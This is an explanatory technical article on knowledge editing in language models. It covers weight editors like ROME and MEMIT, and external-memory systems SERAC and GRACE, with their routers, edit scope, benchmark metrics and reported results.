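# Knowledge editing with external memories and modules: correcting a language model without changing its core weights

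## Correcting a model from outside its weights

Knowledge editing means changing particular answers of a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. It is needed because a model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and some of the facts in that text later become outdated. For example, Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer, became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, according to the government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). A model whose training text ends before that summer will probably still answer "Keir Starmer" if it has no other source. Researchers have used the question of who is prime minister as an example for years. Mitchell's Stanford lecture *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2022) showed GPT-3 answering "Theresa May" in November 2021, more than two years after she had left office.

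A developer can fix the answer by training the model again on newer text, but doing so from scratch is very expensive. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, is cheaper, but it changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training sets) without constraint. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) warn in their survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, that the model can lose valuable older knowledge in the process. The developer can also try weight editing, which calculates a small, targeted change to the weights that turns "Keir Starmer" into "Andy Burnham". Or the developer can leave the weights as they are and add a component outside the core weights that detects questions about the British prime minister and makes sure they get the new answer. The trained model whose core weights stay unchanged is called the base model, and each requested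 change, usually a question with its new answer, is called an edit.

### Why a fact has no single address

Weight editing sounds like the most direct repair, and it would be if the fact sat in one place. To see why it does not, one needs a rough picture of a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately and adds information that comes from its own weights. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write it as

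FFN(x) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

where x is the incoming hidden state, W_fc and W_proj are weight matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of W_fc responds to some pattern in x, and the stronger the response, the more of the matching column of W_proj the layer adds to the hidden state. Such a row and column together make up one neuron.

No single neuron or layer seems to store the fact that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the United Kingdom. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 factual prompts each. For each prompt, they searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer, but only if every layer in it was kept. These sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other. In roughly four out of five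 cases, the search also found a second set that worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use these alternative sets, because the experiment forced the computation through them.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found small groups of neurons and attention components whose removal impairs the model's recall of a fact in one format, such as an open question about a country's official language, but mostly spares recall of the same fact in multiple-choice form. An edit aimed at one format may therefore leave the old answer unchanged in another.

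There is some evidence that knowledge is stored more locally. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron selectively impaired recall about its entity for 131 of 200 popular entities, though the effect was weaker in the six other models they tried. But a neuron tied to Barack Obama gives access to many facts about him, including who his spouse is, so an editor who wants to change only one fact needs a more specific target.

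Even a well-chosen place to write is a shared place. Weight editors commonly treat W_proj as a lookup table in which a vector k, the key, stands for the subject and Wk, the value, carries what the model recalls about it. Suppose an edit requires the key k to produce a new value v. The standard formula makes Wk equal v exactly and disturbs the other entries as little as it can overall. Hu and colleagues work out what happens to the value of some unrelated key k′. It shifts by

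p · (v − Wk), with p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how the model's keys vary together. The shift is zero only if p is zero, which requires the two keys to be perpendicular once C has rescaled the space. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model has to store far more facts than that. So the keys overlap slightly, a condition called superposition, and each edit leaks a little into other facts.

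One leak may not matter, but the shifts add up in sequential editing, where a developer applies edits one after another to the same model, often thousands of them. Models do need repeated edits in practice. Lawless (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* that Burnham is the seventh British prime minister since 2016, so a model trained at the start of that year would have needed six successive edits just to stay correct about who holds the office.

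*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a small change in weights need not have a small effect. Hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the hidden state by c along a direction where its usual size is s, the relative change is c/s, which can be large even for a small c if s is tiny. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest spread is more than a hundred million times the smallest. This undercuts the assumption that a numerically tiny edit must be harmless, though it does not by itself establish that the directions with little variation matter for any answer.

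Three weight editors serve as the usual points of comparison for systems that work from outside:

- ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), picks a middle feed-forward layer by experiments on the hidden states and writes one fact into it by adding a rank-one matrix (a column of numbers multiplied by a row).
- MEMIT, from the same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), calculates the changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers.
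- AlphaEdit (2024) first strips from the planned change whatever would alter the layer's output for a large sample of facts that ought to stay.

### The router and the override module

Interception avoids the need to find which part of the network produces "Keir Starmer", but the system has to determine which queries the edit applies to.

Systems of this kind keep an edit memory, a store outside the core weights that holds the edits as text, vectors or small weight matrices. When a query x arrives, a router compares it with the stored edits and gives each edit e a score g(x, e). Write e* for the edit with the highest score and τ for a threshold. Then

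answer(x) = h(x, e*) if g(x, e*) ≥ τ

answer(x) = f(x) otherwise

Here f is the base model and h is the override module, which produces or alters the answer once the router has chosen an edit. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sets out this form, with τ at 0.5, for SERAC, the first full example of it. In later systems g still determines whether an answer should change and h determines how, but the systems differ in what the memory holds and in how they build g and h. Their papers also call the router a scope classifier, a gate or a deferral mechanism.

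The crudest router is a table that requires an exact match, which Mitchell lists among the simple baselines. It gets the edited question right and leaves all other answers unchanged, but it misses rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" Most routers therefore compare meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text. The network is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A router can measure closeness by the distance between two embeddings or by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

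Suppose the memory holds one edit, "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Andy Burnham", and the threshold is 0.5. The scores below are invented for illustration.

- A user types the edited question itself. The router scores it 0.99, and the override module returns "Andy Burnham".
- A user types "Who runs the British government these days?" The wording shares almost nothing with the stored question, but the embeddings lie close, and the score is 0.74. The override module takes in the new query together with the edit and again returns "Andy Burnham".
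- A user types "Why is the sky blue?" The score is 0.01, so the base model answers, exactly as it would have done before the edit, because none of its weights have changed.

If the second query had scored 0.42, the result would have been a missed activation: the router would not have used the override module, and the user would have read "Keir Starmer" with no sign that a correction existed. If "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" had scored 0.6, the result would have been a false activation, and the module might have named Burnham as Canada's prime minister. Raising τ makes false activations rarer but missed activations more common. Reducing both requires a router that better separates queries that need the correction from those that don't.

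### How far an edit reaches

The edit scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. Rewordings clearly belong to it and the colour of the sky clearly does not. The difficulty lies near the border, where, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, some inputs fall inside only by way of reasoning and others merely look as if they belonged. Their examples used Boris Johnson. For Burnham the border runs roughly like this:

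| Query | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister. | Yes | The right answer turns from "true" to "false"; returning "Andy Burnham" would be no answer at all. |
| Of which country is Andy Burnham prime minister? | Yes | The fact is the same, asked backwards. |
| Who is First Lord of the Treasury? | Yes | The prime minister usually holds this office too, but nothing in the wording shows it. |
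| Who was UK prime minister in 2025? | No | The answer is still Keir Starmer. |
| Where did Andy Burnham go to university? | No | Changing jobs did not change the past. |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | No | The wording is one word away, but a change in that post needs its own edit. |

Similar wording is a poor guide to an edit's scope. The deputy question is outside the scope even though it is nearly identical to the edited one, and the Treasury question is inside it despite looking unrelated. The backwards question is also a problem for weight editing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that MEMIT has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

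It is sometimes unclear whether an edit should change the answer to a related question. Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester until 2026, so an older model asked who holds that post will probably name him. The edit makes that answer doubtful but doesn't include his successor's name. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they train their router on examples of what should and should not change.

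### What the tests measure

Reliability is how often the system gives the new answer to the edited question, and generalization is how often it does so for rewordings of that question. A system that answers "Burnham" only when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and still answers "Starmer" to "Who is the UK PM?" scores well on reliability and badly on generalization.

Locality, which some papers call specificity, is how far answers outside the edit scope stay unchanged. Mitchell illustrates its failure with an edited model that outputs "Boris Johnson" when asked which club Lionel Messi plays for. The usual definition, which Ren and colleagues write out, compares the edited model's answer with the base model's, not with the truth. Locality is therefore perfect even if the base model outputs the wrong deputy prime minister before the Burnham edit and the edited model outputs the same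 wrong name.

An edit propagates if the facts that follow from it change too. Ren and colleagues call this portability and include aliases, reversed questions and causal consequences. More demanding tests require several steps. After an edit that names Burnham as prime minister, the question "Of which city-region was the current UK prime minister once mayor?" should yield Greater Manchester, because the base model can supply his career. "Which constituency does the prime minister represent?" is harder. Burnham has sat for Makerfield only since June 2026, so an older base model lacks both facts, and an edit that only names the prime minister supplies just the first.

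Most papers report these quantities on a handful of shared benchmarks.

- ZsRE tests whether an edited answer to a short factual question carries over to rewordings, and uses unrelated questions to check locality. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) prints a sample with a question about the language of OpenCV and an unrelated one about the head of the Spanish Inquisition.
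- CounterFact tests whether a model takes up a statement that is false, so that it cannot simply have known the answer already, while similar subjects keep their true answers.
- MQuAKE tests questions that need several steps, such as the country that created the genre of music a given drummer plays.
- RippleEdits tests whether the logical consequences of an edit change along with it, and whether neighbouring facts that should survive do so.
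- WikiBigEdit tests long runs of real updates, taken from changes to the public database Wikidata.
- UnKE's benchmark tests edits that come as passages of free text instead of single facts.

### Where the interception happens

A system can correct the model at several points between the question and the answer, and the point determines how much of the base model's ability the system can still use. The latest point is the output. After the base model runs as usual, an override module replaces its draft answer or shifts the probabilities of the next words.

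A system can also correct the model through the prompt, by placing a sentence such as "The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham" before the question. Wang and colleagues note that this resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to the model. An edit memory, however, holds corrections, and it should add nothing to the prompt for most queries. The method needs no access to the weights, but it depends on the base model following the inserted sentence when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

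Interception inside a layer requires such access. The override module may swap in a stored hidden state at the chosen layer, or it may switch on extra weights that hold the edit. A common form for extra weights is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

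Wx + BAx

With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, the adapter has rank 8 and contains 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Training adjusts only A and B. ROME's rank-one change has the same mathematical form, but ROME merges it into W, so it applies to every query, whereas a router can switch an adapter off, which restores the original layer exactly.

The earliest point at which an edit can be applied is before the base model runs. The router sends the query and the matching edit to a different model, so the base model never processes the query. This requires no access to the base model's internals, so it works even when the owner offers that model only as a service. However, the second model must handle whatever the question requires beyond the edit without the base model's help.

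## SERAC: a classifier and a second model around the base model

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) corrected a language model from an external memory before SERAC (2022) did. It stored the model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants and used a constraint solver to flip answers that clashed with the rest. The accuracy score rose from 69 to 87, but the memory could hold only true-or-false statements, and the researchers had to supply 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored users' feedback on questions that GPT-3 had misread, for example that "similar to" meant the user wanted a synonym, and added the relevant feedback to the prompt when a similar question arrived. This mostly repaired misunderstood instructions rather than outdated facts, and it worked only if GPT-3 followed the inserted text.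 *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), which came out a few months after SERAC, is the most similar to it. It lets a developer write a rule such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One component estimates whether the condition holds for a given review, and another determines the new verdict. But the system only classifies text, and the developer has to write templates in advance for every kind of rule.

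SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model) accepts any text as an edit and can generate free text in reply. It is "semi-parametric" because it stores some of its knowledge in trained weights and some in a list of examples that can grow without further training.

### From query to answer

The edit memory is a list of edits. The router, which Mitchell and colleagues call the scope classifier, estimates the probability g(x, e) that a query x falls within the scope of an edit e. The override module is a second language model, the counterfactual model, which takes the edit and the query as one piece of text and produces the answer that would be right if the edit were true. For each query, the system finds the edit with the highest probability. If that probability is at least 0.5, only the counterfactual model answers, and otherwise only the base model does.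 Because the system retrieves only one edit per query, edits do not interfere with each other, but the system cannot answer a question that depends on two of them.

Mitchell and colleagues built the router in two ways. The cheaper one computes an embedding u of the query and another of the edit and treats the negative squared distance between them as a log-probability:

g(x, e) = exp(−‖u_x − u_e‖²)

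The score is 0.5 when the squared distance is ln 2, or about 0.69. Every edit therefore applies to inputs within a ball of the same size around its embedding, and training has to place rewordings and implications of the edit inside that ball and similar inputs that the edit shouldn't affect outside it.

The cross-attention router puts the query and an edit into one transformer input, so attention can compare them word by word before the network reduces either to a single vector. It needs more computation than the embedding router because it must run separately on every edit in memory for each query, whereas the embedding router can compute the edits' embeddings once and reuse them.

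Suppose the memory holds "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Andy Burnham" and "Is HCN poisonous? Yes", and a user types "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister." In this invented example, the embedding router computes a squared distance of 0.2 to the Burnham edit, which gives a score of 0.82, and a squared distance of 6 to the cyanide edit, which gives 0.002. The Burnham edit has the higher score, and that score is above the threshold. The counterfactual model therefore receives the edit followed by the user's sentence and outputs "False", and the base model doesn't run. The counterfactual model needs no knowledge of British politics for this, because the answer depends only on whether the two names differ.

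If the user asks who the deputy prime minister is instead, the squared distance might be 0.5 and the score 0.61. That is a false activation, and the counterfactual model will probably output "Andy Burnham".

### What the two models learn

Training requires a set of example edits, each with a query inside its scope, the right answer to that query, and a query outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the in-scope query "The prime minister of the UK is currently who?" and the out-of-scope query "What team does Messi play for?"

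The router learns a yes-or-no classification. Its loss, averaged over the training edits, is

ℓ(φ) = −E[log g(x_in, e) + log(1 − g(x_out, e))]

where φ stands for the router's weights. If it gives the in-scope query 0.9 and the Messi query 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If it gives an out-of-scope question about the deputy prime minister 0.9, that question alone adds 2.30. The loss thus penalises confident mistakes heavily, but the router can learn to separate the deputy from the prime minister only if the training set contains near misses of this kind.

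The counterfactual model, with weights ψ, learns to give the right answer a high probability when it has the edit in front of it:

ℓ(ψ) = −E[log p_ψ(y_in | e, x_in)]

This loss contains no out-of-scope queries. Mitchell and colleagues left them out deliberately, because models that retrieve documents sometimes learn to ignore what they retrieve, and training only on queries where the edit is useful discourages this. The drawback is that the model never learns to disregard an irrelevant edit, so it offers no protection when the router mistakenly sends it an out-of-scope query.

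Neither loss involves the base model, and SERAC does not use the base model's gradient. MEND, an earlier weight editor by the same five researchers, computes the gradient for an edit, which describes how to change each weight to make the new answer more likely. A trained network then converts this gradient into a weight change. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the gradient was a poor guide to an edit's scope. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" may contain little information about the weights that matter for "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" They did not test this directly, but it fits well with a later finding by Elhelo and colleagues that a model can recall the same fact through different components, depending on the question's format. SERAC scores better than MEND, but this is weaker support than it looks, because the two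 methods differ in much more than their use of the gradient.

### Four tasks

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks with three base models, all small even for 2022.

- **QA** uses ZsRE questions, with rewordings inside the scope and randomly chosen questions outside it. The base model is T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the counterfactual model is the much smaller T5-small.
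- **QA-hard** keeps the same edits and models but adds true-or-false and reversed questions to the scope. The out-of-scope questions resemble the edited one.
- **Fact-checking** gives the system a sentence of new evidence as the edit and asks it to judge a claim. Evidence that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases by 23 March should make "Idaho had less than 70 positive coronavirus cases before March 24, 2020" come out true. Base and counterfactual model are both BERT-base.
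- **Dialogue sentiment** uses edits such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", which describe a behaviour instead of supplying an answer. The base model is BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, and so is the counterfactual model.

Edit success is the share of in-scope queries that get the right new answer, so it combines reliability, generalization and, in the harder tasks, some propagation. Drawdown is the share of out-of-scope answers that change, or one minus locality. The dialogue task has no single right reply, so both metrics are defined differently for that task. Edit success is a score for the right sentiment multiplied by a score for staying on topic. Drawdown is how far the probabilities of replies on other topics shift, measured by KL divergence, which can exceed 1.

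The table gives edit success and then drawdown, with ten edits applied at once, or five in the dialogue task.

| Task | MEND | Lookup | Retrieve-and-prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.986 / 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
| Fact-checking | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.565 / 0.010 | 0.627 / 0.010 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
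| Dialogue sentiment | 0.494 / 2.149 | not applicable | 0.506 / 0 | 0.991 / 0 |

The lookup baseline needs no training. It stores the base model's hidden state for each edited question and returns the stored answer word for word whenever a new query's hidden state is close enough. It scores 0.944 on QA, well above MEND, which suggests that QA is not a demanding test. Every in-scope question there is a rewording, so a system only needs to repeat the stored answer. On QA-hard, where the right answer is often "False" or the name of a country, lookup drops to 0.515.

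SERAC's lead in edit success over the next-best method is largest on dialogue (0.49) and QA-hard (0.40). On fact-checking, where the other methods do little better than chance, the lead is 0.25. SERAC also has the highest drawdown of any method compared on that task, at 0.051, so its higher edit success comes with more damage to unrelated claims.

The dialogue edits work on subjects that are not in the training set. BlenderBot's replies about vaccines were nearly always negative before an edit meant to make them positive, and consistently positive after it. But the replies were still only as good as a very small model's. One edited reply begins "i think that they are a good thing. i don't agree with them". Mitchell and colleagues point out that an oppressive government could require companies to use such edits to make chatbots output propaganda.

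Retrieve-and-prompt is an ablation, a version of SERAC without the counterfactual model. It keeps the same router but gives the retrieved edit to the base model. Its edit success on QA-hard was 0.278, against 0.913 for the full system, which shows that finding the right edit was of little use when the base model could not apply it. That model, T5-large, had learned to answer questions from its own weights and had not been trained to prefer a sentence in the input. The result justified a specially trained second model in 2022, but it does not carry over to models that follow text in their prompts well. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) already reports 99.96% reliability on ZsRE for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, when edited with IKE, a method that places the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt.

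Mitchell and colleagues also increased the number of simultaneous QA edits from 1 to 75. SERAC's edit success minus its drawdown barely changed. For MEND and for Editable Neural Networks, which trains the base model in advance to accept quick updates, drawdown exceeded edit success at 75 edits. Training those two on batches of ten did not reliably help. SERAC remains stable because it scores each edit separately, and its memory ends up the same whether a developer adds edits all at once or one after another. But 75 edits is a small memory, and each further edit gives unrelated queries another chance to trigger a false activation.

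### Recognising scope was harder than answering

Because SERAC divides the work between two networks, it is possible to count the mistakes of each. These are the accuracies that Mitchell and colleagues report:

| Queries | Router | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| QA-hard, easy in-scope | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| QA-hard, hard in-scope | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| QA-hard, easy out-of-scope | 99.6% | 12.3% |
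| QA-hard, hard out-of-scope | 96.7% | 4.2% |
| Fact-checking, in-scope | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Fact-checking, easy out-of-scope | 99.3% | not measured |
| Fact-checking, hard out-of-scope | 70.6% | not measured |

On hard in-scope questions, the router fails 14.5% of the time and the counterfactual model fails 1.3% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system gets 84.4% of the hard questions right (0.855 × 0.987) and 98.1% of the easy ones. These average 91.3%, which matches the edit success in the main table. A perfect router would raise that figure by about eight points, compared with less than one point for a perfect counterfactual model.

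So most of the system's errors on hard in-scope questions occur because the classifier fails to send the question to the counterfactual model. A user who asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" gets the base model's answer, although the counterfactual model would almost certainly have answered correctly.

False activations were rare on QA-hard, but when one occurs the answer is nearly always wrong, since the counterfactual model is right on only 4.2% of hard out-of-scope questions. The router's 96.7% may also be somewhat inflated, because Mitchell and colleagues drew these questions from the 100 nearest neighbours of the edited question but skipped the nearest 50 to avoid picking up true rewordings. That probably also removed some of the most confusing near misses.

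In fact-checking, the hard out-of-scope inputs are closer to the edit. They are claims about the same subject that the new evidence doesn't settle. For example, evidence about which American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018 doesn't settle a claim about 1995 to 2017. The router wrongly applied the edit to 29.4% of such claims. On in-scope claims, however, the counterfactual model did slightly worse than the router. Deciding scope was therefore harder than answering on QA-hard and on fact-checking's hard out-of-scope claims, but not on its in-scope claims.

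Changing the router alone gives more direct evidence. On QA-hard, replacing the embedding router with a cross-attention router of the same size raised edit success from 0.921 to 0.983 and cut drawdown from 0.029 to 0.009. On fact-checking, drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074. The gain was larger there probably because of the numbers in the claims. A single vector may not preserve the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths, but a network can easily detect it when it processes both sentences together. A larger embedding network helped much less, raising edit success on QA-hard to 0.945 and changing nothing on fact-checking.

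Murty and colleagues had a similar problem with their patches. They wrote seven rules to improve a model that predicts whether two people in a text are married. Six of the rules lowered the model's score when each was used alone, but all seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9. Their gate was poor at detecting whether a rule applied at all, but fairly good at selecting which of several rules applied best. SERAC has to do both, because it picks the highest-scoring edit and then compares that edit's score with a fixed threshold.

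### Costs and reuse

Each edit takes up about 3 KB, roughly the size of one embedding of 768 four-byte numbers, so even a million edits would need about 3 GB, as much as T5-large occupies in the QA experiment. Most of the extra memory goes to the router and the counterfactual model, whose sizes do not grow with the number of edits. With ten edits, total memory use rose from 2.96 GB to about 3.5 GB on QA, and from 0.38 GB to about 1 GB on the dialogue task, where the additional models are about as big as the base model.

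The embedding router adds little time. An out-of-scope QA query took 92 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the base model alone. An in-scope query took only 31, because T5-small is faster than the T5-large it replaces. On fact-checking, the cross-attention router raised the time from 7 to 19 milliseconds. That router runs once per edit, so a test with ten edits is a poor guide to the time needed with ten thousand. Murty and colleagues, whose gate has the same weakness, suggest making a shortlist with a fast embedding search and running the slower comparison only on those candidates.

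The developer can also use the same trained router and counterfactual model with a different base model. On T5 models of various sizes, edit success stayed above 0.99 on QA and above 0.92 on QA-hard, with drawdown below 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. This was partly expected, because the base model does not answer a query once the router has matched it to an edit. Being able to reuse these components is still a practical advantage over MEND, which requires new training for each base model and access to its gradients. With SERAC, the developer needs to know only how the base model splits text into tokens.

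Mitchell and colleagues at least partly acknowledge each of SERAC's three remaining limits. The memory grows without bound if edits keep arriving, so they suggest periodically training the edits into a copy of the base model. SERAC also needs a set of training edits before it can accept any real ones. In some settings, a small counterfactual model may not be good enough.

SERAC's performance depends heavily on the number and kind of edits used to train it. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) varied the number of training examples from 100 to 5,000 for a Chinese version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. SERAC's reliability, generalization and propagation typically rose with the number of examples. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) trained SERAC on ZsRE and then applied it to other data without further training. On question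 answering, edit success was still 96.9%, but the system preserved the base model's behaviour on only 51.4% of the inputs that it should have left alone. SERAC's ability to use an edit transferred to the new data much better than its ability to recognize when an edit did not apply.

### A small model in place of a large one

The most serious objection to the design is that the user loses the base model's abilities even when the router works correctly. The loss is greater when the base model is better. Suppose someone asks a capable assistant to draft a letter to the British prime minister about flood defences. The letter needs Burnham's name, so the query arguably falls within the scope of the edit, and the router sends the entire task to the counterfactual model. If that model is T5-small, with some 60 million parameters, the letter will have the right name but be very badly written.

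The counterfactual model arguably has an easier job than the base model because it reads a fact from the edit rather than recalling it. Its score of 98.7% on hard in-scope questions suggests that a small network can do this. The argument holds when the answer is in the edit or follows from its wording, but not when the question also requires knowledge that only the base model has, such as which city-region the prime minister was once mayor of.

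Yao and colleagues measured this on GPT-J with three kinds of questions that go beyond rewording. SERAC got 17.8% right when the question used an alias or synonym for the edited subject, 1.3% when it reversed the relation, and 5.5% when it required one further step of reasoning. ROME, which writes the edit into the base model's weights, got 37.4%, 46.4% and 50.9%. These figures don't distinguish cases where SERAC's classifier failed to activate the counterfactual model from cases where that model answered badly, so the classifier may account for some of the gap.

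Results in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) point more clearly to the counterfactual model. On MQuAKE, the benchmark of multi-step questions, SERAC on GPT-J had a reliability of 98.0% but a generalization score of only 18.1%, compared with 26.4% for unedited GPT-J. If the router had never fired, SERAC would have matched that 26.4%, so missed activations cannot explain the lower score. On at least some questions, the router must have fired and the counterfactual model must have given a worse answer than GPT-J. GPT-2 XL shows the same pattern, with 20.1% for SERAC and 25.1% for the unedited model.

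A developer could choose a larger counterfactual model, but one as good as the base model would double the cost of hosting, and training it would incur much of the expense that editing is meant to avoid. In practice, researchers have tended to keep the counterfactual model small. In the settings for *MINED* (2025), a benchmark for facts that change over time, SERAC trains OPT-125M for LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text and is 56 times the size of OPT-125M. For Qwen-VL, another model of this type, the settings list a layer of Qwen-7B instead.

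### Larger and multimodal base models

On direct questions and rewordings, SERAC did well with base models several times larger than T5-large. With T5-XL (3 billion parameters), Yao and colleagues found scores above 98% for reliability, generalization and locality on both ZsRE and CounterFact. SERAC handled batches of up to 100 edits perfectly and stayed stable when edits were made one after another, while ROME was already deteriorating at 100 sequential edits. They did not test 1,000 simultaneous edits because SERAC needed more memory than they had, so the figure of 3 KB per edit leaves out much of the memory their tests required.

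For GPT-J the published results disagree:

| Benchmark and source | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, Yao and colleagues | 90.2% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| ZsRE, *An Information-Theoretic Framework* | 97.1% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| CounterFact, Yao and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| CounterFact, *An Information-Theoretic Framework* | 88.9% | 43.9% | 81.3% |

The ZsRE scores are reasonably close, but on CounterFact, SERAC's edits carry over to nearly all rewordings in one paper and to fewer than half in the other. The scores alone do not explain the gap, but a difference in training data is an obvious possibility, because SERAC learns from its training edits which inputs an edit should affect. A single good score on CounterFact is therefore weak evidence that SERAC handles rewordings well.

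Scope can be misjudged in another way in multimodal models, which take images as well as text, because the same question can need different answers for different pictures. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for editing these models and tested SERAC, among other methods, on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. They measure locality separately for text-only questions and questions about images, and they test generalization with reworded questions and newly generated versions of the picture.

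*MedMKEB* (2025) applies the same distinction to medical images. Across five base models, SERAC's locality was between 99.8% and 100% on text questions but only between about 4% and 19% on image questions, which means the system changed most of the answers about unrelated images. One plausible cause is a router that compares only the wording. Two questions about whether a scan shows a fracture can be identical word for word, so such a router would treat them the same even when the edit applies to only one of the scans. Reliability ranged from about 30% to 95% depending on the base model, but it fell by less than two points as the number of intervening edits grew from 10 to 100, so the memory kept its edits.

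## GRACE and HoReN: stored corrections inside one layer

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) replaces one hidden state partway through the base model's computation, and the layers above still produce the answer. SERAC, by contrast, bypasses the base model for edited questions. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues designed GRACE for a developer who has only a stream of the model's mistakes and the right answer to each (*Aging with GRACE*, 2022). Unlike SERAC, it doesn't need to be trained on example edits first.

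### Keys, values and radii

The developer chooses one layer of the base model and attaches an edit memory to it, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call a codebook. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model got the question wrong.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The radius is how close a later hidden state must come to the key for the entry to apply.

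Suppose the edit should make the model answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Andy Burnham". GRACE runs the question up to the chosen layer and saves the hidden state there as the key. The value starts as a random vector, which GRACE adjusts by gradient descent, for 100 steps in the experiments, until the layers above turn it into "Andy Burnham". Only the value changes during this training. In a model that writes text one token at a time, GRACE uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token as the key and replaces only that hidden state with the value.

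When a new query produces the hidden state h, GRACE finds the nearest key k, with value v and radius ε, and computes

output = v if ‖h − k‖ < ε

output = layer(h) otherwise

The router is therefore a distance test that needs no training. The test adds little time because a computer can compare h with all keys at once. On a small T5 model, answers took 1.32 times as long with GRACE as without it, and that ratio stayed level as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries.

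### Add, expand and split

Every new key starts with the same radius, ε_init, which the developer sets. When an edit arrives, GRACE measures the distance d from the edit's hidden state to the nearest existing key and follows one of three rules.

- **Add.** If d is greater than ε + ε_init, the new entry's region would not overlap the old one, so GRACE adds it with radius ε_init.
- **Expand.** If the regions would overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE adds no entry and enlarges the existing radius instead.
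- **Split.** If the regions would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds the new key and sets both radii to d/2, so that the regions touch without overlapping.

The rules work the same way on a line as in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a real hidden state. Suppose one key is at 0 with radius 3, so it covers everything between −3 and 3, and new keys also start with radius 3. An edit with a different answer is then added at 4. Since 4 is less than 3 + 3, the regions would overlap, so the split sets both radii to 2. The first edit now covers −2 to 2, and the second covers 2 to 6.

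After the split, a query at 2.5 gets the second edit instead of the first, as intended. But a query at −2.5, which also used to get the first edit, now falls back to the base model, even though the conflict was on the other side of the key and no other edit covers that point. If that query was a rewording of the first question, the user gets the outdated answer again.

If the edit at 4 had shared the first edit's answer, the radius would have grown, also in both directions. The paper is inconsistent about how far. In its text, the radius grows just enough to include the new query, which makes it 4 here, but in its pseudocode, ε_init is added, which makes it 6.

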